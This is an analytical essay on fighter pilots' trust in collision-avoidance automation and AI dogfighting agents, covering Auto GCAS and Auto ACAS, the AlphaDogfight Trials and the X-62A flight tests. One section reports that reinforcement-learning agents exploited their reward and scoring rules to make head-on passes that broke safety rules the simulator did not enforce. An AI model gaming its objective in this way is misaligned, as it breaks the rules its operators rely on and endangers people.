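Israel followed in December 2026, when its defence ministry signed a contract worth tens of millions of dollars to fit Auto GCAS to the air force's F-16s, according to Maariv's *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים*. Tal Galaor, who heads Lockheed Martin's Israeli division, announced the deal at a defence technology conference. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) says the purpose is to prevent crashes when a pilot loses consciousness or becomes disoriented.

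None of these public explanations mentions pilot acceptance. An F-16 pilot writing for Fighter Sweep around the time of the upgrade said that fighter communities had long requested the pilot-activated recovery button. That request does not show that pilots also wanted software to take over on its own. The writer had been disoriented in flight and had a friend who ejected at night seconds before hitting the water, and thought that Auto GCAS helped too.

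Pilots' acceptance of Auto GCAS may still have influenced the buyers, since a navy or air force would have had little reason to pay for the system if it had heard that F-16 pilots routinely switched it off. But the American surveys and interviews can't show how Israeli or naval pilots will react. Unlike F-16 pilots new to the squadrons, Super Hornet crews have spent years with a system that warned them and left the recovery to them, so some may see an automatic takeover as a loss of control.

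## 2008 to 2017: avoiding other aircraft, and first reactions to autonomous wingmen

Auto GCAS does not stop fighters from hitting each other. Midair collisions account for about 24 per cent of F-16 losses, according to AFRL. Mapes (2017), in *Fighter/Attack Midair Collision Prevention with the Automatic Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, ranks them as the second leading cause of death in fighters and attack aircraft. The programme that finished the Auto GCAS research between 2008 and 2010 therefore also worked on Auto ACAS, which is designed to prevent collisions between aircraft, and on Auto ICAS (Automatic Integrated Collision Avoidance System), which combines the two.

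### Why another aircraft is harder to avoid

Unlike the ground, another aircraft can turn while the computer is still predicting its path. Fighters also get close to each other on purpose when they fly in formation, inspect each other for battle damage or practice dogfighting, so proximity is poor evidence of danger.

Turner, Lehmann and colleagues (2012), in *Automatic Aircraft Collision Avoidance Algorithm Design for Fighter Aircraft*, started from the rule that aircraft in practice combat must typically stay 500 feet apart. If Auto ACAS activates so late that the aircraft miss each other by less than 500 feet, pilots who follow the rule should never trigger it. But it must still activate early enough to leave some margin, because its position estimates for both aircraft are inexact and the aircraft themselves take up some of the space.

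The other aircraft may also lack the system. Suppose that a fighter pulls 5 g, or 49 m/s², at right angles to its path. Ignoring the time it takes to roll, it moves ½ × 49 × t² metres sideways in t seconds, so to open a gap of 60 m by itself it needs

√(2 × 60 / 49) ≈ 1.6 seconds.

If the other aircraft pulls the opposite way at the same moment, each has to move only 30 m, which takes about 1.1 seconds. An equipped fighter must therefore act about half a second earlier against an unequipped aircraft. That is a large difference when pilots tolerate ground recoveries that start at most about 1.5 seconds early. The pilot of the unequipped aircraft might also pull in the same direction, which would cancel the escape.

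### How two computers agree on an escape

In *Automatic Aircraft Collision Avoidance System for Air Combat Maneuvering* (2002), Saab engineers Sundqvist and Persson described an early solution from a joint programme with the United States. As in Auto GCAS, the software predicts where each aircraft would go if an escape began now. This is easier than predicting where the pilots will fly, because the autopilot would fly the escape in a fixed way. Each aircraft claims the space along its escape path, with room for its wingspan and for errors in position and prediction, and sends the claim to the others by data link. When the claimed spaces are about to overlap, all the aircraft involved fly the last escapes that were still clear.

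In Saab's simulations, the distance at which the escape began varied greatly. Dividing it by the closing speed (and assuming that the crossing paths met at a right angle) gives a much steadier time to collision:

| Encounter | Distance when the escape began | Time to collision | Closest distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Head-on, both at Mach 0.8 | 1,050 m | 2.0 s | 69 m |
| Crossing, both at Mach 0.8 | 770 m | 2.1 s | 44 m |
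| Overtaking, Mach 0.8 behind Mach 0.6 | 170 m | 2.6 s | 61 m |

The table also casts doubt on a popular description of the system. Warrior Maven's *Air Force averts supersonic mid air crashes* says the computer takes control once two aircraft are within 500 feet of each other. In the head-on case, that would leave 0.3 seconds, far too little time for them to get out of the way.

The later American design, described by Turner and colleagues, chooses from more escape manoeuvres, nine in all. Seven are 5 g pulls at different bank angles, one is a gentle push downwards, and one continues whatever the pilot was doing. The computer first picks the three aircraft that pose the greatest risk, judged by distance and closing speed. It then rules out manoeuvres that don't suit the encounter. In a nearly head-on meeting, for example, it keeps only banks to the right, so that both aircraft turn right,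 as the rules of the road require.

Each aircraft then predicts up to three escape paths 4.5 seconds ahead and broadcasts them. Four aircraft can produce 81 combinations (3⁴), and each aircraft's computer independently scores them by how far apart they would keep the aircraft. A cone around each chosen path represents its uncertainty. The escape begins when two cones touch.

The computers can fall out of step because messages take time to arrive, much as two people who meet in a corridor can keep stepping to the same side. The engineers let the computers change their choice of escape only at intervals, so that each one has time to receive the others' latest plans. This makes the system slower to respond to a sudden turn, but an uncoordinated escape could cause the collision it was meant to prevent.

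For the same reason, Auto ACAS sometimes does nothing when aircraft are closest. If the cones already overlap deeply, the software blocks the escape because it can no longer determine which way is safe. It also takes no action when two aircraft are in close formation, which it identifies by a short distance and a low closing speed, so pilots who drift together slowly in formation get no protection. Here too, "do no harm" and "do not interfere" take priority over preventing a collision.

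Pilots have little chance to veto an escape maneuver once it starts. Most maneuvers last two or three seconds, which Turner and colleagues say is within the reaction time of an alert pilot. In practice, a pilot who objects to the system has to switch it off beforehand.

### Flight tests

The joint programme flew its version in 2003 with two F-16s and simulated targets. FlightGlobal's *"Very different" version of civil system provides last-minute automatic avoidance* reported that the US Air Force had declared the idea feasible. Turner and colleagues, who were building the successor, were less enthusiastic. They wrote that the system had consistently prevented collisions, but the data link sometimes failed, pilots did not always accept the manoeuvres, and the software could not handle very rapid changes in geometry.

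In 2013, students at the Air Force Test Pilot School flew five missions with the new software and recorded 29 automatic avoidances. *TPS students ready Auto ACAS for initial testing* (Mowry, 2013) quotes the project pilot, Major James Hayes, as saying that the team was impressed by how well the system avoided collisions. One aircraft always held its course while the other manoeuvred, which made the test easier and meant it did not show whether two aircraft could coordinate an escape. The testers also did not all agree on whether the software did what an average pilot would do. Hayes worried that pilots would turn the system off if it activated when they didn't want it to.

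By 2017 the Air Force was testing a system that combined ground and air collision avoidance. In *Inside View*, the journalist Guy Norris described a test flight in the back seat of one of two F-16s. The crews could not safely aim at each other, so they flew at different heights and had the software treat the jets as if they were at the same height. In the hardest run, they met head-on at low altitude between two peaks. Both jets banked right and pulled 5 g in a climbing turn, and Norris's jet passed between the mountain and the other aircraft. Separate ground and air systems might have commanded conflicting escape maneuvers in that situation, which is the main argument for combining them.

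In another run, the two jets flew toward each other, both at Mach 1.2. The chevrons on the display met and the aircraft rolled and pulled at once. Had they been at the same height, they would have missed each other by 352 feet. They were closing at about 2,400 feet a second, so a pilot who needed two seconds to react would have had to begin when the jets were 4,800 feet apart.

In one crossing run in which both jets had entered each other's exclusion zones, the system activated but neither aircraft manoeuvred. It was probably designed to respond this way when aircraft were already too close, but a pilot in that situation might expect it to save them.

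The part of the flight most relevant to pilots' acceptance was a practice gun attack, flown with the automatic manoeuvres disabled and a tone set to sound whenever the system would have taken over. Norris reports that the pilot, Major Jameel Janjua, followed the other jet through a hard evasive turn to within 375 feet, well inside the training limit, without hearing the tone. Janjua said that the system would have failed "as soon as we have someone who makes a conscious decision to turn" it off. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single flight by a test pilot who had been told to make gross errors, so it is weak evidence of how often the system would take over when squadron pilots didn't want it to.

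### A tested system that squadrons do not have

As of December 2026, no air force appears to have announced that it has put Auto ACAS or the combined system into service. AFRL said in the early 2020s that the software was ready but the aircraft lacked a data link that was both fast and encrypted. The tests had used a link in a wingtip training pod, which could not be fielded for technical and logistical reasons. Money and priorities probably mattered too. Norris, in *Next Steps For Auto-Integrated Collision Avoidance On F-16*, quotes Lockheed Martin's programme manager, Ed Griffin, as saying, "There is no official requirement for ICAS right now."

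In July 2025, The Aviationist's *U.S. and UK Are Developing Collision Avoidance Tech for the F-35* described the automatic system as still in development. Both aircraft need the link, which must update their positions at least 20 times a second. At that rate, two jets closing at 2,400 feet a second come 120 feet closer between updates. A related system meant to keep F-35s away from airliners was in flight test, but the F-35 programme had deferred it from the aircraft's next major upgrade.

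The forecast benefits have also shrunk. Norris reported in 2017 that putting the combined system in F-16s and F-35s would save 57 aircraft and 40 pilots by 2040, but AFRL later forecast savings of 18 aircraft and eight pilots. The first forecast may have included crashes into terrain that Auto GCAS alone would prevent once the F-35 had it. If so, the second is a better estimate of the added benefit of avoiding other aircraft.

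### What squadron pilots expected

The researchers studying squadron pilots' trust in Auto GCAS also asked them about two systems they did not have: Auto ACAS and an autonomous wingman, an uncrewed aircraft that would fly itself and follow general orders from the pilot leading the flight. They interviewed 131 F-16 pilots from nine units and 35 F-22 pilots from two, for 20 to 30 minutes each. After answering questions about ground collision avoidance, the pilots read a description of each new system and said what the biggest barrier, or barriers, to trusting it would be.

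| Pilots | Main barriers for Auto ACAS | Main barriers for an autonomous wingman |
| --- | --- | --- |
| F-16 | Reliability, data connections, interference | Added workload, reliability, no human decision maker |
| F-22 | Interference, tactical disadvantage in combat | Added workload, no human decision maker, poor adaptation to new situations |

The pilots' worries about Auto ACAS closely matched the engineers'. The pilots did not want it to stop them from flying close to another jet in dogfight practice or when checking it for damage, and some feared that it would steer them into a neighbour in formation. They doubted that such complicated software and data links would work reliably, especially around aircraft without the system. But they saw value in it as a last resort, if it was very reliable and rarely interfered.

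The F-22 pilots' fear of a disadvantage in combat is harder to judge. Turner and colleagues had designed Auto ACAS for training, where most of the Air Force's midair collisions happened, and did not require it to work on operational missions. Pilots who understood this might have worried less, unless they expected the Air Force to extend its use later.

These opinions were probably not very firm. After the interviews, most of the pilots had a chance to talk to an expert on Auto ACAS, and the researchers noticed that the pilots' trust rose almost immediately when the expert showed them a video of a successful test at high speed and close range. This informal observation suggests that the pilots learned much less from reading a description than from seeing the system work.

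Fighter pilots' main complaint about the autonomous wingman was that they expected directing another aircraft to add to their already heavy workload. A later experiment gives this some support. Fighter pilots reported a higher workload from an unreliable drone than from reliable ones, according to PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*. Part of the added workload may therefore come from unreliability, because a pilot has to keep checking a wingman that makes mistakes.

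Pilots also worried that, with no human aboard, the wingman would make the wrong decision in a difficult situation, and they asked who would be accountable for what it did. Some mentioned the risk that it could be hacked or fly into them. They saw advantages too, such as being able to send it against dangerous targets, use it to jam enemy missile batteries, or have it carry extra weapons and sensors.

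### Trust in performance and trust in intent

Roughly, the answers about Auto ACAS concern trust in performance, and those about wingmen concern trust in intent. Trust in performance means expecting a system to do its job reliably without getting in the way. Trust in intent means expecting that, when a system has several options, it will choose as the pilot would want and for reasons the pilot would accept. Auto ACAS is only meant to avoid collisions, so pilots mostly need to know whether it does that well and at the right time. A wingman that flies perfectly could still choose badly if it had to decide between staying with its leader and attacking a target.

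The interviews support this distinction but do not prove it. The researchers gave two possible reasons for the broader doubts about the wingman: it would act in a wider range of situations, and it was a less mature idea. Auto ACAS had been through flight tests and resembled a system already in the F-16, whereas uncrewed wingmen, which have flown since, were then only a concept. The pilots may have asked about the wingman's judgement partly because they had little other information about it. The questions about Auto GCAS at the start of each interview may also have led pilots to think about interference before they read about Auto ACAS. The most common objection to the wingman concerned workload rather than intent.

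Flight tests can measure how often Auto ACAS acts too early or too late, because there is an agreed right time for it to act. Testing can do less to build trust in an autonomous wingman, because the situations it could face are too varied to test one by one and experts may disagree about the right choice in some of them. The researchers therefore recommended teaching pilots the wingman's goals, their order of priority and its rules of engagement, and then training pilots and machines together in unfamiliar situations. They doubted that making the machine think like a human, as pilots seemed to want, was the best approach.

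Explanations may not be enough to restore pilots' trust in an AI teammate that has acted unethically. In *The complex relationship of AI ethics and trust in human-AI teaming*, pilots considering this scenario said they would want to understand how the AI had reached its decision before trusting it again, but they doubted that they could understand a machine's reasoning.

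## 2019 to 2024: AI agents in simulated and real dogfights

When pilots voiced doubts about autonomous wingmen in the mid-2010s, no machine-learning software had yet flown a fighter. In 2019 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, began the Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme to develop software that could. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) gives the aim as "trusted, scalable, human-level, AI-driven autonomy". DARPA wanted the software to fly the dogfight while the pilot, in the same cockpit, managed the wider battle.

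Colonel James Valpiani, who commanded the Air Force Test Pilot School, told Defense News that dogfighting suited this aim because it is dangerous and hard to master, and so a demanding test of trust. Unlike Auto GCAS, an AI agent in a dogfight chooses every manoeuvre until the fight ends.

The programme manager, Colonel Daniel Javorsek, planned to build trust in steps, from simulation to small drones, then a jet trainer and finally an F-16 (Javorsek, 2021, *Air Combat Simulation and Training*).

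### The AlphaDogfight Trials

DARPA began with a competition in simulation. DeMay, White and colleagues ran it at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory and describe it in *AlphaDogfight Trials* (2022). Eight teams, from small companies to Lockheed Martin, each built an AI agent to fly a simulated F-16 against a single opponent. The agents could barely fly at the first trial in November 2019, but within months the best were using recognisable fighter manoeuvres. The final took place online from 18 to 20 August 2020.

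The simulated fights had no bullets. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, who built Lockheed Martin's agent, set out the scoring rules. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and within about one degree of where its nose pointed. At a distance of d feet, the damage per second was

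D = (3,000 − d) / 2,500

so an opponent at 1,000 feet lost health four times as fast as one at 2,500 feet. An aircraft lost if its health ran out or if it went below 1,000 feet, the "hard deck" that stood in for the ground. A fight that lasted 300 seconds was a draw.

These rules rewarded precise aim. One degree is about 52 feet to either side of the aiming point at a range of 3,000 feet, and only 17 feet at 1,000. If two fighters fly straight at each other and close at 1,600 feet a second, they cross the scoring zone in about 1.6 seconds. Because the range is always the same for both, the one that keeps its nose on the other for longer does more damage.

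Heron Systems, a company of about 30 people, won the competition with an agent called Falco, which beat Lockheed Martin's agent by 16 fights to 4 in the final. Benjamin Bell, Falco's lead developer, told Aviation Week that Falco won because its control was smooth. Falco adjusted its controls about 10 times a second, while many rivals seemed to do so 50 times. When Falco and an opponent attacked each other head-on, Falco kept scoring during the fractions of a second when the opponent's aim wandered.

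### How Falco learned to attack head-on

Heron trained Falco by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually shifts towards actions that bring higher rewards. The reward depended mainly on the angle and distance to the opponent. Falco practised for about five weeks against a league of 102 other agents, which had different rewards and designs. Heron's vice president, Brett Darcey, said in Overt Defense's *Exclusive Interview* (2020) that Falco had 31 years of simulated flight experience.

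Accounts of Falco's training don't quite agree. Darcey also accepted a figure of four billion steps and thought each lasted a tenth of a second, which comes to about 13 years rather than 31. Aviation Week's reference to billions of dogfights cannot be right either, since 31 years has room for only about 33 million fights of 30 seconds each. On any of these figures, Falco had far more practice than a human could get. Thirty-one years is about 270,000 hours of flight, and the pilot it later faced had a little over 2,000 in the F-16.

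Falco learned to attack head-on without being programmed to. Darcey thinks the tactic emerged because the agents in the league became so good at ordinary manoeuvring that their fights ended in draws. Only agents that shot during the first pass won, and Heron kept the winners.

Lockheed Martin's agent also learned head-on attacks because of how it was rewarded. The agent switched between three separately trained styles of flying. Two were rewarded for pointing at the opponent from any direction, including the front. The third was penalized for getting too close, but only when chasing an opponent from behind. None of the three was penalized for a near miss between oncoming aircraft.

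Training rules prohibit human pilots from attacking this way. According to Aviation Week, pilots must stay at least 500 feet apart and must not fire the gun at an angle of more than 135 degrees, which rules out nearly head-on shots. The simulation enforced neither rule, and Javorsek said both aircraft were "violating routinely". Falco sometimes passed within 100 feet of its opponent, according to the Center for Public Integrity.

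The distance rule is partly for training safety, and a pilot at war might accept a greater risk of collision. But a pilot who destroys an aircraft at very close range may fly into the wreckage, and that danger is the same in war. The simulated fight stopped when the opponent's health ran out, so Falco never had to fly through debris. Its best tactic might therefore have been less successful in a real fight, even with equally good aim.

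### What the 5–0 score showed

On the last day, Falco fought an F-16 instructor pilot, call sign Banger, who had graduated from the Air Force's weapons instructor course. Banger sat in a chair with replica controls and wore a virtual-reality headset. Falco won all five fights in about ten minutes, mostly with quick shots as the aircraft first met.

In the fifth fight, Banger survived the early passes by turning out of Falco's plane of motion, then took the fight down towards the hard deck. This was sensible, because Heron's agents had hit the deck in almost half their defensive situations in earlier trials. Heron had since trained them to avoid it, and Falco won again.

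Five straight wins alone would be consistent with a true winning rate as low as 55 per cent (the 95 per cent lower confidence limit). However, Pope and colleagues report that Lockheed Martin's agent also beat a weapons course graduate 5–0 at the event. Two separately built agents therefore won all ten fights against expert pilots, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

The agents also had an advantage in information. The simulator gave them the exact position, speed and attitude of both aircraft, with no sensor errors. Banger, the human pilot, had to read much of the same information from a display and turn it into stick movements. A real aircraft would have to find its opponent with radar or cameras, and an error of one degree would be enough to make it miss.

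Other conditions helped the human. Banger did not have to endure the high g-forces of a real fight, and could learn from one fight to the next, which the rules did not allow the agents to do. But Banger thought that years of obeying the training rules had created habits that Falco could exploit. A different pilot, or Banger with a few weeks of practice under the simulator's rules, might have overcome some of this disadvantage.

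Darcey did not dispute that Falco had a great advantage. He said the purpose was to show that the technology deserved to be taken seriously, and the result supports that. Javorsek went further in his slides, calling it "not debatable" that pilots without AI assistance will lose to an adversary who has it. Ten minutes of simulated gunfighting cannot establish this for combat with missiles, unreliable sensors and more than two aircraft.

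The trials produced little evidence about trust beyond a few remarks. Banger said that claiming not to trust the AI's fine control would show a lack of integrity. Javorsek said he would count the event a success if it convinced even a couple of pilots that the agent was making smart decisions. He also said that the fighter community "just doesn't inherently trust this stuff quite yet". DARPA does not appear to have surveyed pilots before and after the event, so it is unclear whether the broadcast, which was viewed 440,000 times, changed many minds.

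Banger's remark was also about trust in performance, whereas pilots interviewed about autonomous wingmen had worried at least as much about judgement and workload. Falco did not address those worries. It could not accept human input, and Darcey expected it to cope badly beside a human wingman, because it would act as if the wingman would make the same head-on passes, which a human would not. He compared this with a video game in which people playing alongside an AI felt they were solving a puzzle to work out what it needed them to do.

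### Measuring trust while software flies

ACE's researchers wanted to measure trust during a flight instead of asking about it afterwards. Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, describes a virtual-reality cockpit that the company SoarTech built for this work. Software flies the dogfight while the pilot does other tasks and can take over at any time. Sensors record signals such as heart rate, sweating and eye movements. A computer then compares the pilot's trust with the software's likely performance and changes the display if the two do not match.

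Taylor borrows a definition of mismatched trust from Okamura and Yamada, who use three probabilities. P(auto) is the chance that the software will succeed, P(man) is the chance that the pilot would succeed by hand, and P(trust) is the pilot's estimate of P(auto). The pilot over-trusts the software if

P(trust) > P(man) > P(auto)

and under-trusts it if

P(trust) < P(man) < P(auto).

Suppose a pilot would win 60 per cent of fights by hand and believes the software would win 70 per cent. If the software would actually win 50 per cent, the pilot over-trusts it and will wrongly leave it in control. If it would win 90 per cent, the pilot underestimates it by 20 points but still makes the right choice, so under this definition the pilot does not under-trust it. On Lee and See's diagram, the same pilot would be under-trusting. The narrower definition is practical because it includes only errors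 that lead to the wrong choice of who flies.

Its weakness is that someone has to know P(auto) and P(man) in a fight that changes every second. SoarTech's display showed an estimated chance of winning in the next 30 seconds, but Taylor reports that this number was hard to compute and useful only if it was reliable. Pilots found a simpler indicator useful. It showed whether the software classified the aircraft as offensive, neutral or defensive, and some pilots wanted to see it only when they were on the defensive.

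SoarTech also tried a cue that showed the direction and strength of the next hard manoeuvre, like the chevrons in Auto GCAS that warn of a fly-up. The cue did not work fully during the evaluation. Taylor expected it to matter more in a real aircraft, where an unexpected turn would throw the pilot about.

Researchers at the University of Iowa made the measurements in flight, using two-seat L-29 jet trainers with sensors in the cockpit. The main published study is *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation* (Highland, Schnell and colleagues, 2022). Nine evaluation pilots went through nine combat scenarios. Each pilot worked on a mission management task while monitoring an autonomous agent that controlled the aircraft in a dogfight.

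Highland and colleagues identified three possible signs of trust that a computer could calculate during the flight: whether the pilot disengaged the autonomy, how much the pilot cross-checked it, and the pilot's mental workload. They validated these against conventional trust ratings. They did not determine whether the trust they measured was appropriate, and left that to future work.

The study had only nine pilots, so one unusually wary or relaxed pilot could shift the averages, even if all nine flew all nine scenarios for a total of 81 runs. A correlation across nine people must exceed about 0.67 to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level, so a study of this size can detect only strong relationships. The participants also came from the test pilot community, whose job is to look for faults in new systems, and squadron pilots might check the software less.

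*Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* reports a later experiment in which pilots did combat tasks during live manoeuvres, with and without a system meant to guide their attention. They did their tasks better, reported more trust and had a lower workload with the system. The experiment only simulated autonomous agents being in control, presumably while a human flew. If the pilots knew or suspected this, their reactions may be a poor guide to how they would feel about an agent that was really flying.

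The rise in trust is also hard to interpret. If pilots had trusted the software too little, the system brought their trust closer to the right level, but if their trust had been about right, the system made them trust the software too much. The improvement in task performance is more clearly good, provided the pilots did not achieve it by neglecting to watch for dangerous manoeuvres.

### Why each signal can mislead

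Every signal that the researchers used can change for reasons that have nothing to do with trust.

| Signal | What it may show | What else could cause it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Few takeovers | The pilot trusts the software | The pilot is too busy to notice a problem, or wants the test to continue |
| Few glances at the software | The pilot feels no need to check it | Another task demands the pilot's eyes |
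| Low workload or heart rate | The pilot is at ease | The manoeuvres are gentle, or the pilot has lost interest |
| Good work on the battle task | The pilot is not distracted by worry | The task is easy, or the pilot has practised it |
| High trust rating | The pilot thinks well of the software | The pilot wants to please the researchers, or remembers only the end of the flight |

Physiological signals are especially difficult to interpret in a fighter because hard manoeuvring affects the body directly. A pilot's heart may beat faster in a 5 g turn whether the pilot or the automation is flying. In the master's thesis *An exploration of pilot workload and attention in autonomously piloted fighter aircraft*, Thompson (2022) studied how, when an autonomous pilot flies, the human pilot's workload depends on factors such as the distance between the aircraft, their relative positions and the human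 pilot's tasks. If workload rises whenever two jets pass close together, a researcher has to subtract that effect before treating the remainder as distrust.

Gaze has a different problem as a measure of trust, because the right amount of checking varies. Looking at the software's displays for a tenth of the time may be reasonable while the opponent is far away but dangerous during a close pass, and an average over the whole flight would hide the difference. The average would also not distinguish a pilot who checks often out of distrust from one who is curious about how the software fights.

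Takeovers are the closest measure of reliance, but they are rare, and the reason for each one matters. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (2025) re-examines flights of a light two-seat aircraft, in which a safety pilot could engage and disengage the autopilot, to trace how trust changed over time. The flights were originally made to develop and demonstrate the autopilot. In such tests a pilot may take over because the planned manoeuvre is finished or the weather has changed, so it would be misleading to count every takeover as a sign of distrust.

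In *Trust in Automation Measures for Aeromedical Settings*, Ranes, Wilkins and colleagues (2024) reviewed ten years of research on self-reported, physiological and behavioural measures of trust. Research scientists rated the quality of the studies, and military pilots rated whether each measure would be appropriate in operational settings. Of 57 measures, Ranes and colleagues recommended 28, recommended 23 with caution and rejected 6.

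Slightly fewer than half of the measures therefore received a clear recommendation, but a recommended measure may still be inaccurate in a fighter. Pilots can judge whether a sensor would get in their way, but not whether its readings reflect trust, and the supporting studies may come from quiet laboratories. Ranes and colleagues say researchers still need to test how well the measures work in operational conditions.

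Combining several signals would help researchers measure trust. If a pilot rates the software highly, seldom looks at it, does the battle task well and takes over only when it makes a mistake, trust is the most natural explanation. To show that this trust is well calibrated, researchers must include fights in which the software is worse than the pilot. If the software always does well, a pilot who trusts it blindly will behave the same way as one who trusts it for good reasons.

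In January 2023, the Test Pilot School held a simulator event that DARPA called a Trust Capstone, to gauge how closely pilots and agents were aligned. DARPA planned to follow it with trust-calibration flights in a modified F-16 later that year. No results from those flights appear to be public.

### AI agents in a real F-16

That aircraft was the X-62A, also known as VISTA, a two-seat F-16 whose computers can imitate the handling of other aircraft. DARPA used it to skip the planned stage with small drones, which saved at least a year. AFRL reports that AI agents flew it 12 times against simulated opponents between 1 and 16 December 2022. Some of the agents came from ACE and others from an AFRL programme on longer-range combat, and engineers could switch between them in minutes.

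Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who had taken over as ACE's programme manager, said there were no major problems but some differences from simulation. Even the same simulation can produce different fights on two computers. Pope and colleagues found that identical agents given identical inputs produced outputs that differed by about one part in a million on different graphics processors. With 50 decisions a second, these differences sometimes grew until a win became a loss. The team reduced the problem by cutting off the later decimal places, but the variation shows why success in simulation was weak evidence of how an agent would behave in the air.

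The agents also needed limits that the simulated competition had lacked. According to a Defense Department list quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests*, the team trained and tested the agents to stay within the aircraft's flight limits, avoid the ground and other aircraft, obey combat training rules and weapons engagement zones, and keep a clear line of fire. It did this "in advance of formal verification methods", meaning that the team had tested the agents' compliance but not proved it mathematically.

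It is unclear how much of this good behaviour the agents had learned and how much other software imposed on them. Johns Hopkins APL built the program that connected every agent to the aircraft, and says its work included training rules and safety protocols. If that program blocked or corrected unsafe commands, it may be partly responsible for the safe flights. Relying on such a program need not be a weakness, since Auto GCAS works on the same principle. But a pilot deciding how far to trust an agent would want to know how often the program had to intervene.

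The ACE flights continued until September 2023 and totaled 21. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over that period. Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* reports that the team sometimes revised flight control software within a day, and Defense News adds that the team sometimes uploaded changes while the jet was in the air.

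Such speed would normally be reckless with software that flies an aircraft. Kohler writes that high risk and the lack of independent control had historically kept machine learning out of flight-critical systems. The X-62A carried safety pilots who could disengage the AI by means independent of it. It also had what an AFRL official called a "safety trip system", which let engineers change an agent and fly it again within hours without airworthiness problems. Because the team did not have to trust the agents fully, it could take more risks with them.

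In September 2023 the X-62A fought a human-flown F-16 for two weeks. The crews began with defensive flying, moved on to attacks and finished with nose-to-nose passes, in which the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. This was probably their closing speed, with each jet flying at about 600. The simulated agents of 2020 had passed at about 100 feet. According to a DARPA video cited by Breaking Defense, the X-62A never violated human norms for safe flight.

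### What the absence of takeovers proves

Kohler reports that the safety pilots never had to use the disengagement switch during the dogfights. Three years after AI agents had routinely broken the training rules, safety pilots let other agents fly hard manoeuvres near a crewed aircraft.

The 21 flights are not strong evidence that takeovers would be rare in wider use. Even if each flight was a fair and independent trial and no pilot took over on any of them, the true rate could be as high as 13 per cent of flights (the 95 per cent upper limit). Only some of those flights were dogfights against a real F-16. If there were ten of these, the limit for dogfights would be 26 per cent. Counting individual engagements would give a lower figure, but officials have not published how many there were. By comparison, test crews recorded 1,670 fly-ups without a failure before the Air Force fielded Auto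 GCAS.

The calculation also treats every flight as a test of the same system, but the team kept changing the software, and the pilots on board switched between different agents. A clean flight by one version provides some evidence about the next version's safety, but less than it provides about the version that flew. Frequent revisions made the programme quick but also made its safety record harder to interpret.

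The tests were also designed to avoid surprises. Engineers had tried the agents in simulation, and the crews increased the difficulty gradually. Everyone knew where the opponent was, roughly what it would do and which rules it would follow. These sensible precautions removed many of the situations in which a pilot in combat might want to take over, such as a damaged sensor or a second enemy.

The safety pilots may not have had time to intervene late in a close pass. At a closing speed of 1,200 miles an hour, or 1,760 feet a second, two jets cover 2,000 feet in about 1.1 seconds. An alert pilot needs about 2 seconds to begin a recovery reliably, by which time the jets would be 3,520 feet closer. Near the closest point of a pass, safety must have depended mostly on the planned separation and the encoded limits. A safety pilot could prevent a bad pass by acting early, but a decision not to use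 the switch in the last second is little evidence of trust.

The safety pilots also watched the software closely, whereas ACE was meant to let a pilot leave it alone and manage a battle. Defense News describes two pilots aboard the X-62A who monitored its systems and changed agents. Both let the agents fly, so the agents evidently did nothing alarming enough to make an attentive test pilot step in, but this doesn't show that a single busy pilot would notice a mistake or be comfortable not watching for one.

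The statements also do not cover automatic interventions. A safety trip system presumably disconnects the agent when the aircraft exceeds some limit, without waiting for the pilot. The claim that no pilot used the switch would be true even if the system had done this several times. The number of automatic disconnections would be more informative about the agents than the number of pilot takeovers, but officials do not appear to have released it.

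### The missing win rate

Officials also did not say how often the X-62A won. Breaking Defense reported that they withheld the figures for national security reasons, and Hefron said that asking who won did not capture the nuance of the tests. The purpose was to show that the team could test AI agents safely in air combat. That is a reasonable goal for a first series of flights, but a pilot would also need to know how well an agent fights. An agent could avoid every takeover by flying timidly and still be of little use in a fight.

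Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, spoke more openly in December 2023. He said that DARPA had briefed him on tests of crewed against uncrewed fighters and that "the AI wins routinely with the way they structured the test", according to DefenseScoop. It is unclear whether he meant the September flights, simulations or both. The structure of the test matters because starting positions and rules can decide a dogfight. The X-62A started some fights at a disadvantage, and winning from there would show much more skill than winning from behind the opponent.

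Kendall attributed the AI's success to its speed, saying that the best pilot takes a few tenths of a second to act and the AI takes a microsecond. He exaggerated the difference, at least for the agents of 2020. Falco adjusted its controls only about ten times a second and beat rivals that adjusted theirs more often. It still acted sooner than a pilot could, but its developers credited its wins to steady aim and varied training.

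### The Air Force Secretary's flight

On 2 May 2024 Kendall flew in the X-62A. Hatch and Kozaitis report in *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards* that he sat in the front seat, with a safety pilot also aboard. The Los Angeles Times (2024) describes an hour-long flight in which the AI flew at more than 550 miles an hour, pulled 5 g and came within 1,000 feet of a human-flown F-16, half the closest distance reported from the September tests.

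Kendall said afterwards that he had seen enough to trust the AI, which was still learning, to decide whether to launch weapons in war. In an interview carried by Fortune (2024), he said of such AI that it was "a security risk not to have it". He had made himself vulnerable to the software by boarding the aircraft, though the safety pilot and the encoded limits reduced that risk. He may have been trusting them, and the people who built the system, as much as the AI.

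The flight gave little support to Kendall's claim about weapons. It showed that the agent could manoeuvre into a firing position, but not that it could identify a target correctly or recognise when to hold fire, because the X-62A carried out simulated attacks on an aircraft that everyone involved knew to be the opponent. Kendall was extending his trust in the agent's flying to a kind of judgement that the flight had not tested.

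The ACE team had been running tests since April to prepare for the flight, and Kendall had already said that the programme's successes contributed to his decision to go ahead with collaborative combat aircraft, on which the Air Force planned to spend billions of dollars. He had reasons to want the flight to go well and to say so if it did. A squadron pilot with no stake in the programme, on a routine flight with an agent, would be a better witness.

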